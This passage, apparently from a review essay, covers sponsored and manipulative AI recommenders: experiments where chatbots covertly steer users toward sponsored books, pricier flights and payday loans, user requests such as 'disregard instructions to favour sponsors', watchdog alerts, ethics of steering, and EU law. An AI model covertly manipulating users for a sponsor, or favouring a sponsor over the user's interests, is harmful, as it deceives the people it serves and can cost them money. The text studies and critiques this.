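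| Agent | Purchases: shifted to a harmful option | Purchases: shifted to the good option | Emotional problems: shifted to a harmful option | Emotional problems: shifted to the good option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

These figures come from the results section. For purchases, the abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the manipulative one, which would shrink the gap from 33 points to 27. The effect is large either way. But shifts to a harmful option include switches from one harmful option to another, so not everyone in the 61.4% had started with a good choice.

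The list of tactics made no detectable difference to these shifts. GPT-4o could already use the same tactics without the list, so this result doesn't show that a larger repertoire adds nothing. The list did make participants more suspicious. On purchases, 28.9% of participants who talked to the agent with tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13.2% for the plain manipulative agent and none for the neutral one. Even so, 78.9% described the agent with tactics as helpful.

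Sabour and colleagues tested a hostile adviser on participants who had nothing real at stake, since they lost no money by choosing the scam and judged it against someone else's needs. Results may also differ by subject and country. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on finance, health and public policy, and found significant differences between the United States, the United Kingdom and India. They warn against generalising across regions.

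### Asking for a comparison table

Users can also try to counter a sponsor's instructions. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Just Ask for a Table* by giving scripted requests to twelve language models, with no human participants. They built on a study by Wu and colleagues, who had found that most of the 23 models they tested recommended an expensive sponsored flight. In the scenario, a travel-booking assistant whose instructions mention its sponsors can offer a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or another with a comparable schedule for $500 to $700.

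Maier and colleagues added one short request at a time to the user's message and counted how often the model still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Added request | Ten open models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
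| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The request for a table nearly eliminated the sponsored recommendations, but it also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. Without the table, that instruction reduced the rate to 2.4% on the open models, so the table accounts for little of the drop there. Maier and colleagues didn't test a request for a table alone.

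This approach works better for choosing a flight than for choosing a novel, because a reader has no simple criterion for novels to give the model. A table also can't include a product that the recommender never retrieves. And such requests can help only users who suspect a problem or are in the habit of asking.

The starting rates are less certain than the effect of the request, because they depend on which language model classifies the replies. When three models classified the same replies from the open models, the starting rates were 47%, 65% and 71%. The table request reduced the rate to below 2% with all three classifiers.

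GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendations depended more on the user's wealth than on the sponsor's commission. The model recommended the sponsored flight to 10–15% of users with $500 and to 88–93% of those with $200,000. At any level of wealth, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points. The model apparently took into account whether a user could afford the expensive flight, even though a wealthy user had no evident reason to want it.

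The models did not show that restraint in a scenario about loans. The assistant was told to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans, and the user described financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted such loans in all 200 replies, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts come from a keyword search, which would also count a warning against the lenders as a promotion. Maier and colleagues estimate the overcount at under 2% from a check of 30 replies, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate several times higher.

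The researchers consider comparison useful except when the product is harmful, because a person in distress may be unable to shop around. But they tested the added requests only on flights, so nobody knows whether asking for a table of borrowing costs would have helped. The OpenAI models in this study are also several generations old.

### Warnings that arrive during the conversation

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested a separate program, shown as an animated dog, that monitors a chat and alerts the user to flattery, brand bias and three other suspect patterns. The 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a work presentation, and the chatbot followed a script containing these patterns.

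Participants who got no help accepted 71.7% of the recommendations that contained a scripted pattern. Alerts shown as the pattern appeared lowered this to 53.7%. Three other kinds of help had no significant effect: a briefing beforehand, a briefing that also required a written response during the chat, and an immediate alert that required a written response. With the last, the rate was 63.0%, which did not differ reliably from either 71.7% or 53.7%. The groups had only about 30 people each, so the trial can't show that requiring a written response weakened the alert.

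The successful alerts did not make people better at spotting manipulation. In every group, the median participant flagged none of the suspect messages, and reported awareness did not differ significantly between groups. Participants flagged flattery least often (4.0%) and went along with it most often (77.0%). The trial did not test whether alerts discouraged people from following good advice.

Other results also show that people can notice steering without resisting it. In the experiment by Werner and colleagues, people who noticed the steering still moved towards the favoured product. Labels did not reliably protect the eBook readers. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an experiment in which participants who correctly identified the steering still often chose the promoted option. These results bear on the dispute about Zaire, the woman who recognised targeted baby advertisements but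 began to doubt her decision anyway, because the effects should have disappeared if people could simply discount an influence once they knew about it.

### Shoppers outside the laboratory

Participants in the eBook experiment had to choose a book, whereas real shoppers can ignore the chatbot, shop elsewhere or buy nothing. Iannelli and Ai (2026) followed such shoppers by linking their conversations with five AI assistants to their later visits to twenty large online retailers, in *Straight to the Product*. The main analysis covers people who had not visited the store in the past week and whose assistant mentioned it before they did.

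About 2.07% of answers that named a specific product at a store led to a visit to that product's page within a day, compared with a rate of 0.02% based on the same people's visits in earlier weeks. This is about a hundredfold increase, but about 98% of the answers did not lead to such a visit. When people opened a product page at the store, they looked at a product from their own answer 44% of the time. The figure was 1.5% when Iannelli and Ai substituted a similar answer that the assistant had given to someone else.

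The comparison with other people's answers makes it unlikely that shoppers were just visiting a store's most popular products, but it can't rule out that they would have found the same product by searching. Shoppers had mentioned only 8% of the matched products earlier in their messages, but a detailed request may point to one product however the shopper looks for it. Iannelli and Ai, who work for Scrunch AI, withheld sample sizes as commercially sensitive, and their data cover visits without purchases.

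Shoppers also viewed at least two products in 31.4% of visits after an answer, compared with 26.2% of their other visits. The store often couldn't tell that an assistant was involved, because 89% of visits after a recommendation carried no sign of the assistant's link. A regulator who relied on stores' referral records would therefore miss most of this influence.

*From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) found a similar movement from AI answers to brands' websites. It acknowledges a similar gap in the evidence, because a sudden interest in a brand could prompt both the recommendation and the visit. To test this, Iannelli and Ai propose randomising which of several suitable products an assistant names and then counting the visits.

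Figures on how often people reject advice are harder to interpret. Broderick (2026), in *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands*, reports research in which shoppers rejected about six in ten products that AI assistants suggested. Advice can strongly influence people even when they reject most of the suggestions. For example, a reader who saw five books in the chat and chose the sponsored one rejected 80% of the suggestions but still did what the sponsor wanted.

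*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), an analysis of ChatGPT logs, counts conversation turns instead of products. ChatGPT successfully steered the user in 18.3% of turns, tried and failed in 24.6%, and made no attempt in the rest. About 43% of its attempts therefore succeeded. The steering counted here isn't limited to shopping or to a sponsor's aims, so this figure can't be compared with the 61.2% in the eBook experiment.

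Many shoppers say they would not let AI make even part of a choice for them. In a January 2026 survey of 322 US consumers by the consultancy Gartner (2026), 31% said they would let AI narrow their options for household supplies, and 28% said so for personal electronics. When AI only narrows the options, the shopper still decides what to buy, but the recommender can leave out products that compete with a sponsor's.

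Laboratory chatbots may also differ from the ones people use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of deployed systems, found that ChatGPT stated a first-person preference for a product in 79% of answers that recommended one, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews. The audit also sent queries through the developer interfaces that researchers often use. On average, only 12.0% of the websites displayed as sources matched those in the ChatGPT app, and 14.8% matched for Gemini.

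### Separating the number of messages from the aim to persuade

The eBook experiment compares recommenders with very different recommendation spaces. Each book had one fixed description in the chat-placement group, while the model could write almost anything about a book in the persuasion group. The increase from 26.8% to 61.2% is consistent with the idea, suggested by the theorems on Q-learners, that a larger *m* lets a recommender steer users to more of the possible choices.

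However, the model's instructions changed at the same time. A chatbot with the same freedom to write but no instruction to persuade might have chosen neutral descriptions and had little effect. The hidden-persuasion group shows how much instructions can matter, since its rate fell by 20 points with the same screen and models. That comparison is also ambiguous, because telling a model to be subtle rules out some messages. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the jump came from having more possible messages.

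To isolate the effect of how many messages a system can choose from, researchers could write 30 short, persuasive recommendations of similar length for each book in advance. For each participant, a computer would randomly choose one of five suitable books as the target and draw a pool of 1, 3, 10 or 30 of that book's messages. A prediction program would pick the message most likely to persuade that participant, who would see only that one. The aim, the model, the screen and the amount of text would then be the same for everyone. Participants would never learn the size of the pool, so they couldn't respond to it.

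The program would first need data from a pilot study that showed every message to the same number of people. Otherwise, it might have less data on each message in a large pool, and the experiment could not separate the effect of pool size from the effect of prediction quality. In a control group, the program would pick messages from the pool at random. Pool size should make no difference there, so a difference would reveal a flaw in the design. Another group would see neutral descriptions, as a baseline for measuring influence.

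Suppose any single message would get 30% of people to choose the target. If the messages work independently and the program predicts perfectly, it would succeed with 30% of people when it has one message, 66% with three and 97% with ten. If every message works on the same 30% of people, the rate would stay at 30% however many messages it has. Real results would probably fall in between, and where they fall would show how much new messages add to old ones. Because the target is random, the success rate is also a lower bound on steering potential, which here means the average share of the five books that the program could get a person to choose.

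Salvi and colleagues planned for 400 people per group to detect a difference of about 10 points. Detecting a difference of 5 points takes about four times as many, or 1,600 per group. That is 6,400 people for the four pool sizes, before adding the control groups.

The same design could test whether suspicion limits how much the adviser benefits from extra messages. Researchers would tell half the participants that the adviser earns a commission on the target book. If those participants reason about the adviser's motives, a larger pool of messages should help the adviser less with them than with the others.

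One choice of book can't show how people learn from experience, so studying that requires a repeated task. In each of several hundred rounds, participants could see a coloured signal from a set of 3 or 30, then choose one of three routes. For some participants, an algorithm would choose the signals to steer them towards a target route. Others would see the same signals equally often but in random order. If people learn as Q-learners do, using 30 signals instead of 3 should increase choices of the target route more with the algorithm than with the random order. If they ignore the colours, as most of the students did with "@" and "#", the number of signals should make no difference.

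## When steering users is justified

A chatbot instructed to sell can steer people towards a sponsor's book, and a navigation app might use similar influence to shorten everyone's commute. Even if this influence is manipulative, it may be permissible if its purpose is good enough. Critics ask what the steering achieves, who chose its purpose, and whether anyone could stop them from choosing a worse one.

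### The case for steering and the case against

Defenders of steering often begin with the fact that some option has to come first. If nobody arranges a choice to help people, the arrangement will still influence them, perhaps for the worse. Schmidt (2017) calls this the inevitability argument in *The Power to Nudge*. In a reply Schmidt quotes, the philosophers Hausman and Welch hold that someone who shapes another person's choice on purpose imposes their will on that person, even if an unplanned arrangement would have influenced the choice just as strongly.

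The inevitability argument is weaker for recommenders than it seems. A shop has to put some kettle first, but it could sort kettles by price or let customers pick the order, rather than choose the order that steers them towards a target. A random order doesn't steer people towards anyone's goal, but it is almost useless to someone facing 5,000 books. People want help choosing, and sometimes they want help overcoming their own habits. Schmidt's example is pension saving. Many employees who would like to save more join no plan when they face a long list, and automatic enrolment with a right to opt out gets far more of them to save. Coordination is another argument for steering, since in some road networks every driver is better off if an app stops them all from taking the routes that suit them best individually.

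Critics object that steering bypasses the user's reasons. For example, an employee who stays in a pension plan out of inertia hasn't judged the plan to be good. Critics also object that someone other than the user chooses the goal, and that a method built for a good goal also works for a bad one. Carissimo and colleagues concede that nothing prevents their own algorithm from steering drivers towards some other goal, and they call their model "as alarming as it may be insightful".

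A recommender that steers users by choosing among meaningless colours gives them nothing to question. Defenders can answer that every useful skill can be misused, and that a doctor who explains treatments well could also sell unnecessary ones. But a patient can question the doctor and ask for a second opinion.

### One driver on a slower route

Suppose 100 drivers use the Braess network, where a shortcut leads everyone onto the same two narrow roads. If they all take the shortcut, the trip takes 40 minutes. If an app keeps everyone off it and divides them evenly between the two outer routes, the trip takes 30. One driver asks for the fastest way to work, and the app shows the upper route without comment, even though the shortcut would have taken this driver about 20 minutes.

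The driver's trip is ten minutes shorter than it would be in a city where the recommender steers no one, but ten minutes longer than it would be on the route they asked for. The gain comes from the policy as a whole and the loss from a single recommendation, so defenders and critics of steering can each cite a correct figure.

The case for steering drivers off the shortcut is strong for the first drivers and nearly disappears for the last. When everyone is on the shortcut, sending one driver round adds nothing to that driver's trip and saves the others about 20 minutes in total. Once the other 99 drivers are on the outer routes, keeping the last one off the shortcut adds 9.8 minutes to that driver's trip and saves the 50 drivers on the lower route 12 seconds each, or ten minutes in total. The app could therefore let some drivers refuse with little loss.

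Travel time may also be the wrong measure. Milano and colleagues distinguish a recommender's effects on people's utility from violations of their rights. If someone who asks for the fastest route has a right to a true answer, shortening the average trip doesn't cancel that right. Milano and colleagues also criticise research on the ethics of recommenders for focusing mainly on the person who receives the advice. People who live along the outer routes will hear more traffic, and the drivers can't consent on their behalf.

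### Consent and taking turns

The driver might have ticked a box that lets the app suggest slower routes when this helps traffic. If drivers understood what they were agreeing to, their consent partly answers the complaint that somebody else chose the goal. But it doesn't obviously cover the method, since the simulated recommender kept drivers off the shortcut partly by leaving them with a false belief that it was slow. Agreeing to take a longer road doesn't imply agreeing to be left with false beliefs about the shorter one.

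Consenting once is also different from keeping control. Schmidt borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit in which someone who wants to eat less sugar gives their partner the key to the sweet cupboard, but can get it back with a day's notice. The partner interferes with the person's choices, but only on terms the person still sets. For ticking a consent box to give drivers similar control, they would need to find out later what the app had done with their permission, and be able to withdraw it without losing access to the map.

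Milano and colleagues warn that such controls can shift responsibility onto users who have power over the system only in name, and that people who understand the technology end up better protected than people who don't.

In the Braess network, drivers also gain by refusing the app's advice. If 20 drivers opt out and take the shortcut, their trip takes 24 minutes and everyone else's takes 32. A rota that gave each driver the shortcut one day in five would spread the advantage, and everyone would average 30.4 minutes. How much the rota matters depends on how long trips would take without the app. If they would take 40 minutes, even drivers who never get a turn gain eight. But the unsteered learners in the simulations did better than 40. If their average were 31, a driver who never got a turn would lose a minute a day, while one on the rota would gain about half a minute.

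Giving drivers equal turns on the shortcut doesn't always share the burden equally. A tourist who drives through once may never get a turn, and a slow day is worse for someone who is late for an operation. A rota also undermines any steering that relies on false beliefs, because drivers learn on their turn that the shortcut is fast. A Q-learner would record this only under the signal it received that day, but a person would probably remember it the next morning, whatever colour the app showed. A fair scheme for people would therefore have to rely on their willingness to wait their turn.

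### Whether disclosure would make the steering fail

Schmidt describes a dilemma that critics have put to defenders of nudging: people can't control those who nudge them secretly, but a nudge may stop working if it is done openly. Schmidt replies that the critics offer no direct evidence that openness stops nudges from working, and cites a study by Loewenstein and colleagues in which telling people about a default did not weaken its effect on their instructions for future medical care. Some people do say in surveys that they would reject a nudge they noticed even if it matched their preferences. Schmidt expects this reaction to be weaker than the tendency to go along with a nudge one agrees with, and would accept somewhat less effective nudges for the sake of openness.

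This reply works well when the steering is for the user's own benefit. In one of Schmidt's examples, a diner wants fries, notices that the burger comes with salad by default, and orders fries instead. That outcome is fine because the default was meant to serve the diner's wishes. But the detour is also meant to help other drivers. If the app tells drivers that the shortcut is ten minutes faster and they take it, the detour fails to serve that purpose.

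Whether steering users without an explanation is justified depends largely on how tempted they would be to ignore open advice. Google's traffic experiment diverted people to routes that took about as long as the original ones, so if it had briefly explained why, few drivers would probably have refused. A shortcut that cuts a third off the trip is harder to resist, but people aren't entirely selfish, and some might accept the longer route if they trusted others to do so.

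Showing that steering still works when disclosed would not be enough to justify it. Readers in the eBook experiment often chose sponsored books even when the screen labelled them as sponsored. Disclosure serves its purpose when people follow a nudge because they agree with it, but if they can't resist the nudge, disclosure informs them without giving them control.

A further question is how much an app should disclose. Schmidt's standard is that a watchful person could, with reasonable effort, recognise a particular nudge and understand its purpose. Announcing a general policy is not enough. Schmidt uses an example from Thaler and Sunstein, the best-known advocates of nudging, in which a government announces that it will use subliminal advertising against crime, but people still cannot spot any particular message. Requiring everyone to notice every nudge is too strict, since an absent-minded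 reader will miss even a plain notice.

A detour labelled "two minutes longer, to ease traffic" meets this standard, but the recommender with 93 colours does not. To understand why the app showed green today, a driver would need to know their own past estimates under every colour and the app's forecast of how today's trip will change those estimates.

The city could instead close the shortcut openly, and selfish drivers would settle into the same 30-minute trips without any false beliefs. Steering seems preferable in one respect, because it doesn't remove an option. But Hausman and Welch argue that hidden influence may threaten liberty more than an open penalty, such as a fine for not wearing a seat belt, because it weakens people's control over their own judgments. Still, closing the road would also keep drivers off the shortcut at night, when using it would do no harm.

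### An unused power to steer

Suppose the company behind the app could mislead drivers but never does. On a familiar view of freedom, which Isaiah Berlin compared to having open doors, the drivers lose no freedom. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds a doorkeeper who can shut the doors at will, so anyone who walks through one does so only with the doorkeeper's permission. Pettit therefore defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody else has uncontrolled power to interfere in one's choices. The traditional example is a slave with a kindly master, who remains a slave even if the master never uses the whip.

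Pettit counts removing, penalizing or misrepresenting an option as interference. A toll on a shortcut and a false travel time are therefore both interference. Paying drivers to take a longer route is not interference if they can refuse the payment, because it only adds an option. Accurate advice does not remove, penalize or misrepresent any option. It also matters whether the people affected control the interference. A toll need not dominate anyone if voters can repeal it, but a company might dominate drivers by being able to falsify travel times, even if it never does.

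An old objection to the republican view of freedom is that it adds nothing to the ordinary wish to be safe from interference. If a company is very unlikely to mislead its users, they are safe, and it seems odd to call them unfree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry answers that a master of exceptionally good character also makes people safe but is still their master. The aim should be to reduce his power or other people's dependence on him, rather than to improve his character.

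Domination comes in degrees, which answers a second objection, that objecting to domination means condemning too much, since any friend could lie about the traffic. For Pettit, the degree depends on how long the power lasts, what kind of interference it allows, and how difficult or dangerous it would be for the powerful party to use it. A friend who lies risks the friendship, while a company that changes what its ranking favours may risk very little if outsiders can't see the change.

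The complaint still seems modest for route advice alone. Pettit's practical test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and few drivers have reason to defer to the owner of a map. The complaint is more serious when people can't easily do without the system. Maas, in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, argues that the basic liberties people need to function as equals increasingly depend on AI, so even systems that seem innocent can dominate citizens. *Digital Domination* (2025) extends the worry to politics, where control over these algorithms gives technology executives influence over elections.

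Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that nobody can be free in Pettit's sense, because a people strong enough to resist their government are also strong enough to dominate any one person. The same could happen with an app under public control if a majority of drivers voted to send all the detours past one neighbourhood. Because domination comes in degrees, a republican can still prefer public control to a company's unchecked discretion, but only if the minority has some way to contest the decision.

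### A large recommendation space and a good record

If a recommender with 10,000 possible messages has given good advice for ten years, that record is evidence of how the company behaves. It is weaker evidence of how the company will behave next year, when it may have a new owner or falling revenue. The record also doesn't show whether anyone could stop the company from changing course. On Pettit's view, the company may therefore be like a kindly master, who treats people well but has unchecked power over them.

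People who reject Pettit's view can object on other grounds. Milano and colleagues point out that exposing someone to a risk can wrong them even if no harm follows, as when a patient recovers despite a doctor's negligence. A good record helps answer this objection because it is evidence that the risk is small, but it does not answer the objection about domination, which would hold even if the risk were close to zero.

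Extra messages add to a company's power only if they let it steer people in ways it otherwise couldn't, so a company with 10,000 messages doesn't necessarily dominate people more than one with three. Who can change the target probably matters more. A company that can secretly change its target in an afternoon may have more uncontrolled power with three messages than a city has with 93 if the city must publish its target and defend it to voters.

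Philosophers disagree about what it takes to control power. The *Republicanism* entry describes a rule-based account, on which power is controlled if effective rules that everyone knows about constrain it, and a democratic account, on which the people affected must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. A company might satisfy the rule-based account by binding itself to a published target that an independent auditor enforces. The democratic account would require drivers or their representatives to have a say in the target.

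Schmidt concludes that, because private companies already nudge people without public control, anyone who worries about domination may have reason to want more public nudging, provided it is transparent and democratic. Public bodies could replace private nudges, restrict them or counteract them. Sometimes the threat of regulation would be enough.

### Judging preference shifts by what users want to want

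Consent is harder to apply when a recommender changes users' tastes, because users who approve of the result may no longer have the tastes they started with. Carroll and colleagues compared users' new preferences with their original ones and with those they would have developed under random recommendations. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) reply that neither comparison separates the changes people welcome from those they don't. They propose judging a shift by the user's meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences.

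The simplest case is a guilty pleasure, such as a film that someone enjoys but wishes they didn't. The opposite case is a dislike that a person would like to lose, and one of the two researchers gives the example of disliking mushrooms. A recipe app that gradually gave this person a taste for mushrooms would change their preferences a lot, and the change would help them. An equally large change would be objectionable if the app strengthened their taste for sweets they were trying to give up.

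People also care how their preferences change, and Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call these concerns "preference-change preferences". A person may want to come to like classical music by listening and reading, but not through a method that works outside their awareness. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that could predict its effect on a user should ask permission first, much as film ratings warn viewers before they buy a ticket. It could also show users what it has inferred about them. A user who sees that the system has classified them as a fan of 1970s musicals could then indicate that the interest was temporary.

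Franklin and colleagues note that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Someone who loves football and faintly wishes they loved opera would not want a service to hide football from them. Designers can't avoid this problem by appealing to what users would want after calm reflection with full information. Franklin and colleagues point out that some people feel their true preferences emerge in emotional moments, so choosing calm reflection as the standard already depends on a meta-preference.

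The main objection is that a recommender could also shape meta-preferences, as Ashton and Franklin admit. It could first change what people want to want, and then change their tastes with their apparent approval. The viewer who came to prefer soap operas to documentaries might have said beforehand that they didn't want to become a soap opera fan, but might say a year later that they are glad they did. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) argues that recommenders can influence who people are as well as what they do. If that is right, the service may have partly shaped the viewer's later answer.

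Ashton and Franklin's best defence is that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby burger bar can change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. Changing that wish might take something as serious as a chronic illness. A recommender that had to change the deeper wish first would face a harder task, though they acknowledge that no one knows how much harder. The illness example may also be a poor guide to the effect of years of small daily suggestions.

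A company could instead record what users want to want before it starts steering them, and stick to those wishes. This would stop it from manufacturing their approval, but it would also hold people to wishes they may have outgrown for good reasons. Asking for permission at each level wouldn't solve the problem, because a system might influence those answers too. The records could also reveal sensitive information. Milano and colleagues observe that a filter against some kind of content reveals that the user may find it distressing. A list of someone's guilty pleasures would be valuable to anyone who wanted to sell them more of the same.

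Berlin, as Pettit recounts, faced a problem in defining freedom. If people were free whenever nothing blocked what they preferred to do, prisoners could free themselves by learning to like prison. Similarly, when a recommender shifts a user's preferences, the user's later approval is weak evidence that the shift was justified, because the shift may have produced the approval. The approval counts for more if the user could foresee the change, could have stopped it and had other sources of advice. A company can arrange all three without knowing users' deepest preferences.

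## Laws, company rules and design limits

Laws can require companies to give users some control over recommendations, for example by disclosing what drives them or letting people turn personalisation off. Some laws also ban manipulation, though they define it more narrowly than most philosophical accounts do. The rules described here regulate methods, payments and data, but none limits how many recommendations a system can choose from.

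### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI. The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. *EU AI Act prohibited practices* lists ten bans, including two that an amendment adds from December 2026. A company that breaks one can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

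Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, divide it into four conditions, and the ban applies only if a case meets all of them:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
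- The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
- The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

If a bookshop in the EU told its chatbot, as in the eBook experiment, to promote sponsored titles and hide that it was doing so, the shop would meet the condition about marketing or use because it would be using an AI system. The Commission also expects the supplier of the underlying language model to build in safeguards and forbid banned uses in its contracts.

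The chatbot's technique would probably count as well. The guidelines describe purposefully manipulative techniques as those designed or objectively aimed to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. The ban also covers influence that people notice but can't resist, so it is wider than the hidden-influence account. It can apply even if no human intended the manipulation, such as when a system picked up manipulative tactics from its training data or because they earned it more reward. Incidental manipulation doesn't count if the provider took suitable precautions. This is close to Graff's test, which depends on whether the risk was predictable and whether the company could have refrained.

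The early draft of the EU's AI Act was much narrower. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* objected that the draft covered only subliminal techniques, whose power to change behaviour is doubtful, and missed ordinary personalisation. The European Parliament then proposed adding manipulative and deceptive techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

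Material distortion means more than a minor influence. As in consumer law, it is enough that the technique was likely to impair the decisions of an average member of the group it targeted, without proof that particular customers changed their minds. Authorities can also consider specific individuals when the influence is highly personalised. In the eBook experiment, hidden persuasion led about 18 more people in every 100 to choose a sponsored book than search placement did. That difference alone doesn't establish material distortion, because lawful persuasion changes choices too. But the European Commission also holds that an informed decision requires some understanding of how the AI may affect one's behaviour, which this chatbot's customers would lack.

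The case against the bookshop fails because it doesn't show the required harm. The guidelines cover physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and the assessment depends on how severe, widespread and reversible the harm is and how vulnerable the people are. The number of people affected matters, but the effect on each person must also be significant. If a chatbot cost two million customers $3 each, the ban would probably still not apply, despite the total loss of $6 million. The critics of the early draft had also asked lawmakers to count lost time and lost autonomy as harms, but neither is on the Commission's list.

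| What the chatbot secretly promotes | Manipulative technique | Material distortion | Significant harm | Banned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sponsored eBook at a normal price | Yes | Probably | No | No |
| A flight that costs $500 more than a similar one | Yes | Probably | Doubtful for most travellers | Probably not |
| A high-cost loan, to someone in financial distress | Yes | Probably | Likely | Probably |

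The loan resembles the scenario in which Maier and colleagues found assistants promoting payday lenders. Article 5(1)(b), which EPR summarises, may also cover it. The provision bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. It doesn't require a manipulative technique, so even an openly labelled sales pitch could break it. It doesn't list tiredness or stress, although a company that can detect these states can profit from them.

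The Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are high. Its guidelines aren't binding. It published them six months before fines became available, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part I*, so their examples are predictions about how the bans will work, not precedents.

### Undisclosed payments in consumer law

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is easier to apply to a bookshop's recommendations than a law that requires significant harm. It bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. An annex lists practices that are always unfair. Since a 2019 amendment, these include providing search results without clearly disclosing that someone paid for a higher position, so a shop that ranks a kettle first because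 its manufacturer paid must say so.

A chatbot's answer is less certain to count as a search result. The directive defines ranking broadly, as the relative prominence a trader gives to products by any technological means, so a court might well rule that it does. Even if it did not, hiding the commercial purpose of a message can still be a misleading omission.

The European Commission's guidelines cite a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that accurate information can mislead through its presentation, so telling the truth is not a complete defence. They also cite a 2024 ruling that an average consumer may have cognitive biases. Both rulings matter for chatbots like those in the eBook experiment, which relied far more on emphasis than on provable falsehoods.

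Authorities have already applied these rules to recommenders. Under pressure from the Commission and national regulators, Booking.com agreed in 2019 to make clear whether payments from hotels had affected their position in its results. The directive could also cover a commercial navigation app that falsely calls a detour "the fastest route". If the app described the detour accurately, there would be little to object to under consumer law, even if the way it influenced users was objectionable on other grounds.

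### Duties of online platforms

The Digital Services Act regulates recommenders more directly, but only on certain services. The act defines an online platform as a service that stores and publishes material for its users, such as a social network or marketplace. A platform or search engine is "very large" if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Article | Who it binds | What it requires |
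|---|---|---|
| 25 | Online platforms, except small firms | Don't design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair free and informed decisions |
| 27 | Online platforms, except small firms | State the main parameters of the recommender, and any options for changing them, in the terms and conditions |
| 34 | Very large platforms and search engines | Assess systemic risks at least once a year, including those from recommenders |
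| 35 | Very large platforms and search engines | Take reasonable measures against those risks, such as testing and adapting recommenders |
| 38 | Very large platforms and search engines | Offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling |

The ban on manipulation in Article 25 of the Digital Services Act excludes practices that consumer law or data protection law already covers. Bird & Bird's *Retail & Consumer* suggests that the article may apply to platforms that use AI agents to recommend or sell products. A shop that sells only its own stock is not a platform, so its chatbot would normally fall outside the article. A weakness of Article 27 is that a company can name its main parameters without publishing the weights that determine which post comes first.

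In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the act. Its reasons included the design of the paid blue checkmark, which misled users about whether X had verified an account, and obstacles to researchers' access to data. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay and highly personalised recommender broke the act. Courts can also enforce the act. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop switching Facebook and Instagram users back to a personalised feed after they had chosen another one.

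### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The act would carry over the directive's content into a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states, and add new rules for digital markets. The Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on it, and its rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force. Under the timetable in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), the whole act would bind companies by 2030 at the latest.

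Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Its wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that it would bind every trader with an online interface, including shops with their own chatbots, which Article 25 does not cover. The proposal also lists ten "dark patterns" that would always be unfair. Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* gives examples such as creating an impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice.

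Article 26 covers software agents that can conclude contracts for a consumer. On first use, the consumer would choose whether to confirm all, some or none of the agent's purchases. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, for example through a commission, or has any other conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation regardless of the consumer's choice. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes this as a duty of loyalty written into a product specification.

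This would do less for users of an ordinary recommender. Article 26 doesn't cover chatbots that can only advise, because they can't conclude a contract. If a chatbot can buy, Article 26 applies even when the user approves each purchase, but that user is already confirming purchases, so the clause adds only a disclosure. Disclosure had little measurable effect on choices in the eBook experiment. Article 26 also excludes financial services, so the payday loan falls under other laws.

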